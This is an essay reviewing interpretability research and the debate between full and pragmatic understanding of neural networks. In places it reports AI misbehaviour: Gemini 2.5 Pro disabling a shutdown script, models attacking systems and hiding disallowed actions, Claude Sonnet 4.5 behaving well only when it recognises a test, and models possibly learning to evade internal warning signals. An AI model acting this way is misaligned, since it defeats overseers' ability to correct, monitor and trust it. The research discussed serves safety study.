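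AttriCoT can still miss a step that the model wrote twice, because removing either copy leaves the other. One version also removes pairs of sentences, but a sum of separate influences can't represent the fact that either copy is enough. Since AttriCoT keeps the later text fixed, it also doesn't show what the model would have written without a step. Wei and colleagues don't examine the model's internal mechanisms either. Researchers could use such scores to find a few decisive sentences and then trace the tokens in them through the network, which would be far more practical than tracing all 4,208 tokens.

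### Agents that write and test explanations

AI agents may be able to do much of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents plain-English descriptions of activations and had them investigate a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. These agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons by looking at the passages that activate each one most and at what it contributes to the output. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

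Success rates are easiest to interpret on narrower tasks, and they vary widely. A language model could use neuron descriptions to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. But in sparse models, only 10% to 15% of the weights had an automatically written description that passed the strictest test.

These rates are for separate parts, but an explanation of a decision has to get many parts right. If an agent is right about each of ten steps 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right 35% of the time. Agents can also exploit weak tests. Heap and colleagues found that automated scores for feature descriptions overlapped between trained and random networks. An agent that only looked for high scores could therefore write a convincing account of a network that had learned nothing. To guard against this, agents should run control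 experiments, and they can run many more of them than people can.

### Full understanding or specific problems

Leo Gao argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, comparing it to using a debugger. Programmers can look for an error by printing a few values at a time, but they learn little from each test and can get a misleading overall picture. A debugger lets them inspect the program directly, and they quickly discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to offer the same advantage when researchers can't answer a question from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming.

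Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. Methods that take too many resources to use on the largest models could still contribute, because an interpretable GPT-1 would help researchers make an interpretable GPT-2.

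Nanda, Engels and colleagues instead start from a specific safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They were disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work, including their own. They also found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

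One example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* required no access to the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it was told it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always allowed the shutdown.

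Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. According to Lindsey, it used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has given more weight to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have become harder to monitor. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context led to its decision. These questions still concern the causes of particular outputs, but answering them may not require explaining the whole network.

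One objection to this approach is that nobody can predict which basic research will matter. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to forecast the uses of their theories before developing them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that open-ended research may produce the most important discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway because it is enjoyable.

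*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply from 2026, argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on a task, researchers will keep the ones that do best on it, whether or not they produce understanding. The DeepMind team answers that the task can be predicting the result of an intervention. That is a good answer as long as researchers choose predictions that competing explanations would get wrong.

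### Do short, faithful descriptions exist?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that aiming for a complete account makes sense. Scientists study complex systems through higher-level patterns. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same by studying and controlling patterns of activity across many neurons.

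Their main argument is about size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller. A summary could cover the common cases but would leave out the unusual ones, which are often where the risks are.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists haven't given up on explaining living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. The comparison is fair for a single forward pass, where researchers can record every number and repeat any experiment. It is less convincing for an agent that samples its tokens and reads web pages, because the agent's behaviour also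 depends on random draws and on the world outside the network.

A model's size is a good reason to doubt that the whole model has a short explanation, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one prediction. For example, Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits for verb agreement. However, even a single prediction can need a long explanation to pass stricter tests, as the adversarial tests of the "princess" circuit showed.

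A commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person must show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter used to hope that good approximate arguments could do this, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and heads that push against the correct answer. The evidence therefore supports short explanations of what usually drives a particular choice, but not ones that hold regardless of what the rest of the network does.

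### What a partial account can establish

Partial understanding has already exposed problems that ordinary tests missed. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They computed the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Steering can have side effects, so some of the 8% may not reflect how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

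Shone and Dunlap studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although the trained models answer fewer questions on the subject correctly. Examining individual neurons helped show how the methods hide it.

In August 2025 Potts could not point to a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. Potts gave the example of GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy, which people noticed from its behaviour and fixed by changing its training and instructions. The findings about Sonnet 4.5, and the faulty training data that activation descriptions helped uncover in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, come closer to an example of interpretability making AI safer. Both came from methods that explain only part of what the model does.

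Such findings can show that a problem exists, but a failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Nanda said in a 2025 interview that there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the alternative as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

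How much protection this gives depends on which concepts the method misses. Repeated readings will usually catch a concept that stays active over many tokens if the misses are random, but not if the method always misses that kind of concept. The J-lens, for example, can't directly show a concept that needs more than one token.

Another commenter on Gao's essay argued that partial methods are limited. If developers use an internal warning signal to correct a model, they may teach it to avoid the signal while keeping the unwanted behaviour. A fuller understanding could let them fix the cause and might be harder to evade. This is plausible, but full understanding doesn't automatically provide a guarantee. Even for one-layer networks, Gross and colleagues' short proofs guaranteed an accuracy lower than the networks' true accuracy.

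For the near term, Potts would rely mainly on tests in which large teams of people and AIs try to make a model misbehave. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them.

### Are the methods catching up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but those components performed worse when the question format changed slightly. Two years later, Anthropic's researchers could trace a prediction in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a few hours, though the result was often unsatisfying. By 2026, Cammarata was reporting interpretable neurons in far larger models.

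Methods that pass stricter tests, such as adversarial parameter decomposition, have not scaled nearly as far. Gao points out that circuits have become much simpler since Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary and John sentences, but the newer circuits come from models that OpenAI trained to be sparse. Nanda, Engels and colleagues see no sign that such training will become efficient enough for the strongest models.

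Researchers also disagree about how significant the neuron results are. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, though this can only be a rough judgement because there is no agreed measure of understanding. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI nevertheless held talks in 2026 about acquiring or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

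The best reason to expect faster progress is that stronger models can also do more of the research. One supporter of Gao's position expects AI to automate much of reverse engineering, so a method may be promising even if it would take people ten years to develop. Agents can already describe thousands of neurons and help with audits. But researchers would still need tests that distinguish true explanations from merely plausible ones.
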